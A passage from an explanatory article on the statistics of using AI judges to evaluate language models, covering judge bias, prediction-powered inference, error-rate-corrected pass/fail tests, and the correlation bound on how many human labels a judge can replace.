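Every time a model is right and the judge is wrong, the model loses a point, so the ranking comes out backwards. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this, because the judge's marks are correct 80% of the time for both models. Real models' knowledge doesn't overlap this neatly, but serious distortions appeared in practice too. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but as a judge it still scrambled the ranking of the ten best models of July 2024.

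In the worst case, a judge with 90% agreement could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. A developer could then trust the ranking only for models more than 20 points apart. If the judge's scores are off by the same amount for every model, the ranking is still correct, but a developer can't tell from the agreement rate whether this is the case.

*Prediction-powered inference* fixes this by measuring the judge's bias separately for each model. People score a small random sample of the model's answers, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set. The developer takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and AI scores on the sample:

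$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(s_j - \tilde s_j\big)$$

where $\tilde s$ is an AI score, $s$ is a human score, $N$ is the size of the large set and $n$ is the size of the sample. Suppose the AI's average is 0.80 on 10,000 answers. On 200 checked answers, people average 0.66 and the AI 0.78. The AI was 0.12 too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is $0.80 + (0.66 - 0.78) = 0.68$.

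This removes the judge's bias relative to the sample but keeps any bias in the sample itself. If specialists had rated the same 200 answers at an average of 0.55, the estimate would have been 0.57. The formula works equally well with either set of labels, so we can't use it to choose between them. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that if some human labels come from people who answered without a real opinion, using those labels to validate a judge spreads the flaw to everything the judge scores.

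The method also corrects only the average. A developer can learn from it that the judge passes too many answers, but not which ones. That is enough for comparing finished models, but RLAIF requires a verdict on each pair of answers, and the correction doesn't improve those verdicts.

Sometimes a developer needs a decision, such as whether a model fails on fewer than 10% of prompts. For this, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate a judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers it flags by mistake. If a model's true failure rate were exactly at the limit $\alpha$, the judge would be expected to flag

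$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

of its answers. For a TPR of 85%, an FPR of 10% and a limit of 10%, that is 17.5%. The model passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer answers than this. The required margin grows when the human sample is small, because the estimates of the judge's error rates are then less certain.

That margin can cancel out the benefit of using the judge. Suppose there are 200 human labels, including 20 failures, and 10,000 AI labels, and we allow a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit. With only the human labels, a model passes if its observed failure rate is below about 6.5%. With the judge just described, its estimated failure rate has to be below about 5.2%, so adding the AI labels makes it harder for a good model to pass, even though the judge agrees with people on nearly 90% of the sample. With a better judge, which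 flags 95% of failures and 2% of good answers, the cutoff rises to about 8%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small sample to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a plausible range. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less variable. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered and similar methods. This method and the one in *Noisy but Valid* both keep any bias in the human labels, and *Noisy but Valid* warns against confusing statistical validity with moral correctness.

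### How many trusted labels can a judge replace?

AI scores are most useful when they rise and fall with the true scores. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two for the model under evaluation. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores and random samples, an unbiased method can stretch the trusted labels by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

no matter how many AI scores it uses.

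| Correlation $\rho$ | Largest possible gain | Trusted labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose that, of the 200 checked answers, the AI passed 34 that people failed and failed 10 that people passed. The two agree on 78%, but $\rho$ is only 0.49. Even with the best weighting, the 10,000 AI scores are worth only about 60 extra human labels.

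The gain is smallest when evaluating a new model that is better than the available judges, which is where developers most want it. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

For example, say a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge misjudges ten of its answers. In the best case, the judge catches all ten of the model's errors and wrongly rejects ten correct answers, so half of its 20 rejections are mistaken. This gives $\rho^2 = 0.44$ and a gain of 1.8. If the judge makes the same number of mistakes but misses some of the model's errors, the gain is smaller. When a model rarely fails, even a fairly accurate judge rejects enough correct answers to obscure the real failures.

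Tests of this on MMLU and MT-Bench used models from 2023 and 2024. With pass-or-fail scores, the gain stayed below two, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a firm verdict helped somewhat, but for the strongest models the gain still didn't reach two.

The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that can run a program doesn't have to be able to write it, and a judge with a search engine can check a citation it couldn't have recalled. Developers may also have enough data to train a specialized judge that is more accurate than the model it evaluates. In these cases a judge can replace far more than half of the trusted labels. There is less reason to expect this for open-ended advice, where recognizing a good answer takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

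The theorem also applies to human raters. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers' labels are a cheap and biased substitute for the desired labels. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are grading, even unlimited votes can replace no more than half of the expert labels.
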